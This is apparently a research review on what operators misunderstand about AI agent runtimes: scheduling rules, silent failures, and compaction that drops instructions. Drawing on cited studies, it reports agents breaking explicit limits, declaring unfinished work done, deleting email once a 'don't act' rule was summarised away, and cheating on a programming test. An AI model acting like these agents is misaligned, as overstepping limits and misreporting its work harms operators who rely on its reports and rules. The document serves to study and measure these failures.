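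Yan concludes that more reliable controls would not have prevented most of these failures, and that operators needed to see what each control covered. This conclusion depends on a count of 17 episodes of unclear enforcement against three of broken controls, all labeled by one person. Yan planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes to check consistency but did not, and an AI assistant proposed some of the categories. If a second coder reclassified five or six episodes like the demo mode as "broken", the argument for better displays would still hold, but the argument for better testing would look much stronger.

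Of the 30 episodes, 12 rest on the reporter's account alone, 14 were reproduced by other people or in controlled comparisons, three were confirmed by the source code or a code change, and one was confirmed by a maintainer. The episodes come from 24 distinct technical problems, so some involve the same problem.

Yan says the sample behind these counts cannot show how common failures are or which product has more of them. Yan looked for well-documented failures, read the reports in order of how promising they seemed, and stopped when the work required too many resources, with 510 high-ranked reports still unread. At that point, each batch of 30 still contained new kinds of problems.

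### People using an agent for the first time

People who file GitHub issues know enough to suspect the software. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people who had never used an agent, though most of them used chatbots often. Each spent an hour with Operator (OpenAI's browser-controlling agent), Manus (a general-purpose agent) or both. They attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They said aloud what they thought was happening, so the researchers heard beliefs that nobody would have put in a bug report.

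Several misunderstandings concerned who was supposed to act next. When Operator needed to sign in to a slide-making website, it asked the person to press "Take Over", log in and hand control back. Some people thought it was asking them to make the slides. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one said. Others gave the agent only the first step of a task, planning to give it the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

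People also misjudged whether the agent was working at all. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people did not notice the failure. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing". Others blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. A frozen agent looked the same on the screen as a busy one, much as engaged and idle cruise control looked the same on Degani's dashboard.

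Participants still liked the products, so user satisfaction is evidently not a sign of accurate beliefs. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the averages ranged from about 70 for Operator to 91 for Manus, both on the slides task.

Shome and colleagues do not report how many participants held each false belief, and they chose tasks simple enough to finish in 20 minutes. The participants used early products. The study first appeared in September 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, so first-time users of today's agents may make different mistakes. The study still shows that false beliefs about the runtime arise within minutes in ordinary people doing ordinary tasks, without any unusual fault in the software.

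### Large collections of bugs and complaints

Two much larger studies seem more promising sources of a rate. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu et al., 2026) classified 5,669 bug reports about five toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph. To compare them with older machine-learning software, it sampled 250 reports from each of four toolkits. In that sample, 13.6% of the bugs came from developers misusing or misunderstanding the toolkit's functions, for example how it manages state or the order of steps. Another 5.7% involved concurrency, a category that includes misunderstandings of how the toolkit handles it. In 4.6%, the documentation did not match the software.

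The percentages are shares of bug reports, not of developers, so their total of about a quarter doesn't measure how many developers misunderstand their runtime. The first two categories also mix false beliefs with slips and with faults in the toolkit. Before counting, Zhu and colleagues removed questions about how to use the toolkits. This made sense for a study of bugs, but confused developers are most likely to show up in those questions.

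In the agent toolkits, 76% of the sampled bugs produced wrong or missing results and only 5.5% caused crashes, compared with 51% in the older machine-learning software. A crash shows the developer that a belief was false, but when an agent carries on and returns a plausible result, the developer can keep the false belief and build on it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched each session for moments when the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these candidates as poorly supported, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

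The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit rule. In 23%, the agent had misreported its work, typically by declaring unfinished work done. About 90% of the episodes did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had violated an explicit limit, for instance by publishing a release without confirmation.

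These are complaints about agents, and they do not show what the developer believed about the runtime. If a developer writes "don't commit anything until I approve" and objects when the agent commits, they may have thought that code would enforce this instruction, or they may have known it was only a request to the model. The transcript would be the same in both cases, but the developer was wrong about the runtime only in the first. One of the study's categories of cause, "context loss", may overlap with lost memory and accounts for 4% of episodes. In another 27%, the cause could not be determined from the conversation.

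A false belief also leaves no trace in these data if the developer never objects, because Tang and colleagues excluded cases where someone quietly fixed the code or never noticed the problem. The developers had all made their session records public, which probably makes them more expert than most. The study did find that in many sessions the agent's own report, the operator's main source of information, was wrong. That is a reason to expect false beliefs about the state of the work, though not about the runtime's rules.

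### Why counting incidents does not give a rate

An error rate is a fraction. The top is the number of times an operator held a false belief, and the bottom is the number of times an operator relied on a belief of that kind, true or false. Incident reports supply neither. They contain only the false beliefs that led to trouble that someone noticed, traced to the runtime and bothered to report:

*reports = operators × share who are wrong × chance that it causes harm × chance that someone reports it*

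Different error rates can therefore produce the same number of reports. For example, two products might each have 10,000 operators. In one, half the operators wrongly believe that a rewind restores deleted mail, but only one in 100 of them ever needs it to. In the other, 5% believe it, and one in ten of them needs it to. As a result, 50 operators of each product lose mail. If a tenth of them complain, each company receives five reports, although operators of the first product are ten times as likely to be wrong.

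Failures are also more likely to be reported when they are easy to see. An operator will likely notice an emptied folder but may never notice that a rule has silently stopped applying. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, so any count made in between would have missed them. In those incidents agents misbehaved, which can happen even when everyone's beliefs about the runtime are correct. Yan's three broken controls, a smaller example, likewise belong in a count of incidents but not in a count of operators' mistakes.

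Better incident reports would help identify causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. These records can show what the runtime did, but an investigator would still have to ask the operator what they had expected, preferably before they learn the outcome and misremember having suspected it. Even a complete archive of incidents would not show how often operators are wrong, because it would lack the total number of cases, including those that caused no incident.

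### A study that could measure it

A researcher could count both the wrong predictions and the total by giving many operators the same situations and asking each of them what will happen next. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used this method with 25 people, who watched the first 20 steps of a recorded run through a simulated environment and predicted the next five actions. The researchers then compared these predictions with the real actions. For agents, a researcher could record an operator's screen during an actual run, stop the recording just before the runtime does something that matters, and check the operators' predictions against the run's log.

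One recording might end as the operator types "stop" during a long command, and another as a laptop goes to sleep an hour before a scheduled run. The participant chooses what happens next from a few options, including "there is no way to tell from this screen", states how confident they are and briefly explains why. Some recordings should end when nothing unusual is about to happen, so that participants don't learn to expect a trick.

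The questions should concern what the runtime does, such as whether it delivers a message or repeats a step, because its code determines the answer. The model's response to a message can differ from one run to the next, so a single log can't show that a prediction about it was unreasonable. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has a ledger of misconceptions that could supply questions, such as the belief that a 30-day cleanup period governs everything Claude Code stores on the operator's machine. The ledger doesn't count how many people hold each belief, but it separates claims that are simply false from those that get a detail wrong or hold only under certain conditions. The study's scoring would need the same distinction, since someone who is wrong about a detail may still act correctly.

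Comparing each prediction with both the documentation and the log would separate operators' mistakes from the software's.

| Prediction matches the documentation | Prediction matches the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The operator is right |
| Yes | No | The software did not do what its makers promised |
| No | Yes | The operator guessed, or has learned from experience something the documentation gets wrong |
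| No | No | The operator misunderstood the rule, or could not see which rule was in force |

The last row combines two problems with different remedies. To tell them apart, the researcher could give a random half of the participants the relevant page of the manual. Mistakes that disappear with the manual were misunderstandings. If mistakes remain, the researcher can include pairs of recordings with identical screens but different hidden states, such as one where compaction kept a rule and one where it dropped it. No one could reliably predict both outcomes from the screen, so the correct answer for each is that the screen does not show whether the rule was kept. A participant who confidently predicts that the rule will hold has made an error that the interface encourages.

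People can predict a system's behavior correctly even when they are wrong about how it works. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people whose mental model fully matched an algorithm predicted its behavior with 97.5% accuracy, but many people with a partly or wholly wrong model also did well. The recordings should therefore include situations where the correct belief and the common wrong ones lead to different predictions, as they did for pilots in the abandoned takeoff.

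The researcher should also record whether each mistake makes the agent seem better or worse than it is. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who predicted how their instructions would shape a chatbot's personality overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones. If operators of agents are similarly optimistic, their errors will be concentrated in the most harmful kind, believing that a safeguard is working when it isn't.

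The choice of participants matters as much as the questions. People who file bug reports or answer surveys on Reddit are not typical, so the sample should come at random from a product's whole list of users, including those who don't write software. With 400 participants and a true error rate of 30% on some question, the estimate would usually fall within about 4.5 percentage points of the truth. To get an overall rate, the researcher would weight each situation by how often it occurs in real use:

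*overall error rate = sum over situations of (how often it occurs × share of operators who are wrong about it)*

If 40% of operators are wrong about what a resumed run repeats, but resuming makes up only 2% of the situations they face, this mistake adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. The figure for each mistake should also be published, because a rare mistake can still cause a payment to be sent twice.

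A permissions experiment shows that a controlled comparison of this kind is practical with ordinary users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, another left the review to a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. People in this group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

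Everyone faced the same seven excessive actions, so Yan could calculate a rate, which can't be done from a collection of incidents. But the rate measures decisions rather than mistaken beliefs. Someone who approves an unrequested purchase may have misunderstood the request, or may have understood it and not minded. Asking participants to predict the result before they decide would distinguish these two cases.

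Even a well-run study would miss some lapses of attention, because it would measure what people know when asked. Participants who are asked what happens next will think about it, but an operator at home may never ask the question. The study's figures would also apply only to the versions tested. A belief that was correct in one month's recordings can be wrong in the next if the product changes its default permission mode, as Claude Code did in version 2.1.283.

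## Will a scheduled agent run when the operator expects?

Operators who are used to cron, the standard Unix program for starting jobs at set times, will expect a scheduled agent to start at the stated time, every time, until someone cancels it. Each part of that belief is false for at least one widely used product, usually by design.

In *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes scheduling a website check for every morning. ChatGPT kept pausing the task for "Too many unread executions", although the user opened the notification and read the result each day. The user suspected that only views in a separate automations panel counted as reading. "I expect scheduling to work like cron," a follow-up post reads. Cron itself skips a job if the computer is asleep when the job is due, so the expectation that a job will always run on schedule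 fits servers, which stay on, better than laptops.

### Three schedulers in one product

Claude Code has three schedulers. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers. Desktop tasks run on the operator's computer, each in a new session. A /loop task repeats a prompt inside an open session, for example after the operator types "/loop 1h check the inbox". The table draws on Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* and its manuals for the other two schedulers, as they stood in October and November 2026.

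| | Cloud task | Desktop task | /loop task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be on | Nothing of the operator's | The computer, awake, with the app open | The computer, with the session open and the agent idle |
| Missed runs | Skipped, for example while the task's GitHub connection is down | One catch-up run, for the latest time missed in the past seven days | One late run if the agent was busy, none if the session was closed |
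| After a restart | Not affected | The schedule remains | The task returns if the operator resumes the session, with exceptions |
| Permissions | A second model usually reviews actions, but some wait for a person | Set separately for each task | The same as the session's |

The permissions row matters most to an operator who will be asleep when the task runs. If a desktop task needs an approval, the run stalls until someone finds its session and answers. Anthropic advises operators to start each new task once by hand and choose "always allow" for every prompt that appears. This prevents most stalls by removing the approval prompts, but it would also remove the safeguard for the operator who wanted the inbox agent to ask before deleting anything.

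Cloud tasks can stall too. They normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, but a run still waits for a person if, for instance, an action matches an "ask" rule or the second model has repeatedly blocked actions. Writing "you have my approval" into the task doesn't prevent this because, according to Anthropic, the saved prompt assigns the work but does not count as consent to anything during the run. Cloud tasks also start with access to every outside service the operator has connected to the account, and can make changes there. A nightly code review may therefore have access to the operator's mail and calendar unless the operator removes those connections.

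An operator who checks the cloud history in the morning may see the run labeled "Succeeded". This label means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, but the agent may not have done the work. If a blocked network request or a missing tool kept the agent from the mailbox, only the transcript shows it.

### What happens to a missed run

Suppose an operator types "/loop 1h report any mail from the last hour", and the task comes due at five past each hour. At 8:55 the operator gives the same session a long job, which ends at 11:10. Checks come due at 9:05, 10:05 and 11:05, but Claude Code waits until the agent is idle and runs the check once, at 11:10. Anthropic's rule is that a task runs once after a busy period, however many scheduled times have passed.

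This can leave a gap that isn't apparent from either report. The 8:05 check covered mail up to 8:05, and the 11:10 check goes back only to 10:10, so neither covers the two hours in between. An instruction to report everything since the last check would close the gap, but an operator who expects a run every hour has no reason to write that instruction.

If the operator sets a desktop task for 9 a.m. and the laptop sleeps all day, the app starts the run when the laptop wakes, which may be 11 p.m. It starts only one catch-up run per task, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. A setting can keep an idle computer awake, but closing the lid still puts it to sleep. An inbox task set for 2 a.m. may therefore start when the operator opens the laptop at breakfast and begins reading the same mail.

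Anthropic suggests adding a condition to the prompt, such as "If it's after 5pm, skip the review". This is only an instruction to the agent, and the desktop manual describes no setting that cancels a run for being too late.

If the operator instead closes a /loop session for the night and resumes it the next day, the task comes back but skips the runs it missed, and it next runs at the first scheduled time after the session resumes. The same missed 9 a.m. check can therefore run late or not at all, depending on which scheduler holds it and, for a /loop task, whether the session was busy or closed.

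### Late and early starts

Even a run that nothing interrupts may not start at the stated minute. If every session's tasks started exactly on schedule, many would call the model at the same moment, so Claude Code shifts their start times. Engineers call this jitter. A recurring /loop task starts late by up to half the gap before its next run, and never by more than 30 minutes:

*longest delay = the smaller of (gap ÷ 2) and 30 minutes*

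In Claude Code, an hourly or daily task can start up to 30 minutes late, and one that runs every ten minutes can start up to five minutes late. When the runs are evenly spaced, the delay is the same each time, so an hourly task that starts at 9:22 will next start at 10:22. Tasks that run every five minutes aren't delayed, and instead start 15 seconds before the five minutes are up so that Claude Code can reuse a stored copy of the prompt before it expires.

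One-time reminders set for the hour or half hour run up to 90 seconds early. Choosing another minute, such as 9:07, avoids this and also helps a cloud task start close to its scheduled time. It does not help with a recurring /loop task, because Claude Code adds the delay to whatever minute the operator picks. Since version 2.1.299, the terminal has shown when a /loop task will next run.

Time zones can cause a much larger error. In cron's notation, "0 9 * * 1-5" means nine o'clock on weekdays. With that expression, a /loop task is scheduled for nine in the operator's local time, but a cloud task is scheduled for nine in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the operator adds a time zone. Nine UTC is one in the morning in San Francisco in winter. The problem affects only operators who type the expression themselves, often those who know cron best, because the cloud scheduler's preset menus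 use local time.

### How a schedule ends

A recurring /loop task expires seven days after the operator creates it. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. If the task reports only problems, the operator may think the silence after day seven means there are none. Anthropic directs people who need a longer schedule to the desktop and cloud schedulers.

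A cloud task that depends on GitHub also skips its runs if the operator's GitHub connection lapses. It resumes by itself if the operator reconnects within 72 hours. Otherwise it turns off, and the operator has to reconnect and switch it back on. A paused subscription also halts cloud tasks, and they stay off after payment resumes until the operator turns them back on.

The opposite mistake is to think a task has stopped when it hasn't. The Escape key ends a loop started with "/loop check the deploy" but not one started with "/loop 5m check the deploy". Without an interval, the model sets a wait of between one minute and one hour after each check, and Claude Code stores a single pending wake-up. Pressing Escape during the wait clears that wake-up and ends the loop. With an interval, Claude Code stores a repeating schedule entry that Escape doesn't clear, so the loop continues until the operator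 cancels it or it expires. Escape also doesn't cancel tasks that the operator scheduled by asking in ordinary language.

Leaving a session does not reliably stop a loop either. If the session is running in the background, pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the operator's terminal, but a loop waiting for its next check continues.

### Rules that changed during 2026

An operator who learned these rules correctly in the spring would now be wrong about several of them. Panaversity's *Scheduled Tasks* (2026), an online lesson last updated on March 13, says that recurring /loop tasks expire after three days, start late by up to 10% of their interval and do not survive a restart. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), a developer's account from the same month, also gives a three-day expiry and says that closing the terminal erases every task. In April, Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code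 Desktop* still said that /loop tasks did not survive restarts.

| Rule | March or April 2026 | October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recurring /loop task expires after | 3 days | 7 days |
| An hourly /loop task starts late by up to | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| After a restart, a /loop task | Is gone | Returns if the operator resumes the session, with exceptions |
| A /loop command without an interval runs | Every 10 minutes | When the model decides |
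| A cloud task waits for approval | Never | In some cases |

Some of these changes reverse the advice an operator should follow. In March, quitting Claude Code reliably removed every /loop task. Now resuming the session restores any unexpired task with a fixed interval, so an operator who relies on the old behavior may find the agent sorting mail again.

The limits on cloud tasks have also changed. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, from the spring, a cloud task could save its code only to branches whose names began with "claude/" unless the operator turned on a setting to allow others. By November, Anthropic described the agent as using such a branch unless the prompt directs it elsewhere, and told operators who want a firm limit to set one in GitHub. An operator who remembers the old default may believe the main branch is still protected, when they now have to set up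 that protection themselves.

The feature's name changed from "scheduled tasks" to "routines" and back, and some screens still use the older name. An operator who looks up that name may find the older rules.

### Other products

Scheduling rules differ between products. OpenAI's *Automations*, the guide to scheduling in Codex as it stood in May 2026, states that the app must be running and the project must be on the computer's disk. The guide doesn't specify whether a run missed overnight will start in the morning, start the next night or never happen. Codex also automatically archives runs that have nothing to report, so an operator who checks only the inbox of findings will see the same empty list whether the agent found nothing or never ran. Operators can use a filter to see all the runs.

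Codex automations also run without asking for approval wherever the organization's policy allows it, and any action that exceeds the automation's sandbox limits fails. A Claude desktop task that needs approval waits for an answer, so an operator used to Claude may look for an approval request in Codex and find a finished run with part of the work missing.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its scheduler is part of a background program called the Gateway, which must be running for any task to start. Schedules survive a restart, but OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the Gateway reschedules overdue agent jobs at startup instead of running them immediately. If a restart interrupts a run before it delivers its result, an eligible job gets one retry. The runtime prompts the agent to check its earlier work first, but OpenClaw does not guarantee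 that each action happens only once.

OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, in which the agent checks for anything that needs attention, every 30 minutes by default. In an earlier version, the agent read its checklist from a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The runtime skipped heartbeats outside the hours the operator had set, and postponed them while other scheduled work was running or waiting. In *v2026.8.1*, heartbeats became ordinary scheduled jobs and the runtime stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md, so editing the file after upgrading has no effect. Operators have to run a migration command to carry their old checklists over.

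The same release notes describe two more exceptions to "every time, until cancelled". A recurring job turns off after ten failed runs in a row and gives instructions for turning it back on. Jobs tied to a time zone skip any run scheduled for a local time that does not occur. In most of the United States, for example, clocks jump from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. one night in March, so a job set for 2 a.m. does not run that night.

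Products also differ in how they handle runs missed while the program was closed. Hermes Agent combines them into one late heartbeat, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, whereas a restored /loop task in Claude Code drops them. Qoder, another coding agent, is the only one of the three that tells the operator about missed runs before handling them, through a prompt at startup.

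### A limit of 17 runs

The schedules above mostly surprise operators by following rules the operators do not know. But in one of Yan's three examples of broken controls, a user of the Codex desktop app limited an hourly schedule to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs. At one run an hour, 17 runs would take less than a day, while 116 would take almost five days.

The owner's count from those logs is the only evidence. Nobody else reproduced the fault, and Yan did not confirm its cause in the code. A limit of 17 should allow only 17 runs, but products can define such a limit in unexpected ways. *Scheduled tasks*, Snowflake's manual for a different desktop agent, describes an option to stop after a set number of occurrences, which counts only successful runs. Under that rule, a schedule whose runs often failed could start far more than 17 times without any defect. Yan does not indicate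 that Codex counts this way.

A second report of Codex not following its schedule settings also rests on a single user's account. Aident's *Codex Scheduled Tasks Running at Wrong Times?*, a software vendor's article, describes a Windows user who had set weekday runs for times including 13:00 and 14:30. At about 13:22, the app showed the next run as 40 minutes away, at roughly 14:02. The task later ran at times that none of the rules could produce.

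The two reports show what an operator needs to notice a scheduler failure, though they can't show how often schedulers fail. The Windows user could compare the countdown on the screen with the rules, but the owner of the hourly schedule had to count runs in a log. Yan proposes that interfaces for recurring tasks show a running count and the next stopping condition. With that display, the owner could have seen the 18th run begin 17 hours after the first.

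## Does the agent still have the rules it was given?

A scheduled run can start on time and still go wrong because the agent no longer has the operator's rules. An operator who types "ask before deleting anything" at 10 p.m. expects the agent to remember it at 4 a.m. Whether it does depends on where the runtime stores that instruction, and operators use "memory" to mean at least four different things.

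### Four things called memory

The context window is all that the model receives, and the transcript is the runtime's log of the session. Stored notes and rule files are text that the runtime keeps outside the conversation and inserts into the context window. In Claude Code, the operator writes rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. Execution state is whatever is running on the machine, such as a test server, a database connection or a half-finished command.

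| | After compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | A summary replaces the older part | Starts fresh |
| Transcript | Still complete | Stays in storage, and the runtime can use it to reopen the old session |
| Notes and rule files | The files are unchanged, but the runtime may not reload all of them at once | The runtime loads the main files at the start and others when the agent needs them |
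| Execution state | Still running | Often gone |

An agent's notes can describe something that was true when they were written but no longer is. In *Persistent Memory Is Not Persistent Execution State*, an article on a software vendor's blog, Mark Effect gives the example of an agent that starts a web server and notes that it is running. The operator then disconnects, which shuts the server down. The note may last for months, and the agent keeps working as if the server were still running. Checkpoints don't solve this either, since they record progress but don't keep a program running.

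The transcript can mislead the operator in the same way. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a report about OpenAI's Codex in which the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return results when it finished, but its turn had already ended and nothing was running. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model.

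### What people believe about chatbot memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how chatbots remember. The interviews centered on ChatGPT's memory feature, which extracts information from conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. The researchers found four mental models among the participants.

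Some participants thought memory lasts for one conversation. One said it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". People who believed this sometimes opened a new chat to clear the system's memory when it was stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought the system learned from their conversations by adding them to its training data, and one of them worried about privacy. A third group thought the system resent the accumulated conversation with each question, summarized it, or picked out important points and stored them separately. The rest said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

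Several of these answers correctly describe mechanisms other than the feature under discussion. The context window does end with the conversation, runtimes do resend the accumulated text with each call, and compaction does summarize. Only the participant who described a separate store of extracted points came close to the feature itself. The interviewees used one word for several mechanisms, as most products do.

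The study doesn't report how many people held each belief, and 18 young chatbot users can't represent operators of agents. But it would be risky for an operator to believe that an agent's memory lasts as long as the conversation. The operator would expect a rule typed at the start of a session to hold until the session closes, but in a long session the runtime may drop it hours earlier.

### How compaction works

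Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the process in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After each reply from the model, the runtime counts the tokens in use. It compacts when

*tokens in use ≥ trigger fraction × size of the context window*

Most runtimes begin compaction when the context window is 90 to 95% full. At 90%, a runtime with a 200,000-token window would begin compaction at 180,000 tokens.

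The runtime then asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize what has happened so far. It starts a fresh context containing only the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. For the overnight inbox, the summary might accurately record that the agent has filed the newsletters up to March and should remove promotional mail next, but omit the rule about asking first. The next compaction summarizes this summary and whatever came after it, so an omitted rule stays lost unless someone repeats it.

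Some runtimes restore certain things afterward. Claude Code, for example, rereads up to five recently modified files. What happens to a rule depends on where the operator put it. The table is based on Anthropic's manual.

| Where the operator put the rule | What happens to it after compaction |
|---|---|
| Typed into the conversation | Survives only if the summary includes it |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | The runtime reads it again from disk |
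| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain files | Goes into the summary with everything else, and returns when the agent next works on a matching file |
| A skill, meaning a saved set of instructions for a procedure | Returns, but the runtime shortens long ones from the end and may drop the oldest |
| A permission rule in the settings | Unaffected, because code enforces it |

An operator can also start compaction by hand and tell the agent what to keep, but this helps only if the operator is present when compaction happens. Claude Code can compact a conversation that the operator has left idle.

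### How often agents break a rule after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures this with nine tasks. Each session contains a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work. The agent then gets a request that would normally lead it to break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. It responds with a single tool call, and a program checks that call for the forbidden effect, for example an address at another company.

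Seven models each attempted every task three times under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in all. The table shows how often the agent took the forbidden action in three of those conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
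| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The rules cut violations from 47% to zero, but one compaction brought them back up to 30%, undoing nearly two thirds of the benefit. DeepSeek's model did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal. But each model had only 27 episodes per condition, so the difference between 16 violations after compaction and 10 without the rule could be chance. The evidence for the overall effect is stronger, since a larger rerun with five of the models found that violations rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

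Whether agents broke the rule depended almost entirely on whether the summary included it. Chen had a separate model check the summaries of 405 compacted conversations, some with tampered input. Agents never broke the rule when it was in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. Three other models judged 81 episodes, and their majority verdicts gave nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

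Long conversations can make models less reliable even without compaction, so Chen tested that explanation separately on GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

The increase in violations also depended on the type of rule. Five of the nine tasks used rules that an organization might set, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on writing in any language but English, and violations rose by 50 points. The other four used general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Violations of these rose by only 6 points because models often refuse to break such norms even without instructions. An instruction to ask before deleting newsletters is closer to the spending limit, because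 nothing in a model's training would make it treat old newsletters as off limits.

Chen also tested three of the models with the five organizational rules placed in different parts of the input. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that a runtime usually preserves in full. They rose by 50 points when the user had typed the rule, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

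The result for memory entries doesn't apply to every product with a memory feature. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's manual, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, which would put it in one of the weak channels. But the runtime rereads the main file after each compaction. A rule is safe if the runtime puts it back, and an operator can't tell whether it will from the word "memory" on a settings page.

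### The model that writes the summary

A runtime can use one model to do the work and another, often a cheaper one, to write the summaries. Chen tested every pairing of three models, running 15 episodes for each. The figures are violation rates.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

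All three agents mostly followed the rule when GLM had written the summary. GLM had seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in more than half the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. An operator who picks a model for its good behavior may be relying on a different model to pass on the rules.

### How far the 30% figure applies

Chen's figure is probably too high for ordinary use, mainly because the summaries were very short. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen argues that developers have reason to compact aggressively, since shorter contexts cost less. The scenarios are also artificial, because every session ends with a request to do what the rule forbids, and most operators seldom ask for something they have banned.

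Newer models have since replaced all seven, and they may write better summaries. Larger context windows also postpone compaction, although Anthropic notes that it works the same way in a window of a million tokens. But losses accumulated when Chen repeated the compaction, and the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also found violations with the memory components of real agent toolkits, at rates of 65% in a LangGraph setup and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that discards the oldest messages. Each of those two tests used 20 episodes and DeepSeek's model, one of the two that did worst in the main experiment.

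Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment much closer to the overnight inbox, prompted by an incident in which an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue of Meta. They asked an agent to suggest messages for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the runtime compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue that didn't authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted email afterward in 30 of them.

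The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 (37%) ended in deletions. The other 47 agents had lost the rule but did nothing wrong, so their operators would have had no reason to suspect anything. An operator could mistake several such nights for proof that the agent remembers the rule.

The experiment used one openly available model, gpt-oss-120b. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and found that the summarizing methods kept 17% on average. Opening the constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised one model's retention from 9% to 22%. The researchers had made most of these conversations by joining separate ones together, which may make a single early instruction unusually easy to lose. But with 126 constraints that people had written in real coding requests, no method kept more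 than 28.6%.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real sessions between developers and Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction in 44 sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second model. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of rules about what not to do or touch. The last two percentages are based on small numbers, since about 96 of the 269 constraints were requirements and the rest were spread over six categories.

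This is the best available estimate of how often an operator would be wrong to assume that a typed "don't touch" rule survived. It covers only one compaction, and Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents in these sessions then broke the missing rules.

In one programming test, agents had three rules against cheating and went through repeated compactions. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7. The missing rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

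Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to finish the task, which doesn't include what was off limits. Their performance results fit this. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly, the quality of the work hardly changed whether compaction came early or late. Good work is therefore weak evidence that the agent still has its rules.

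### When the agent loses track of its own work

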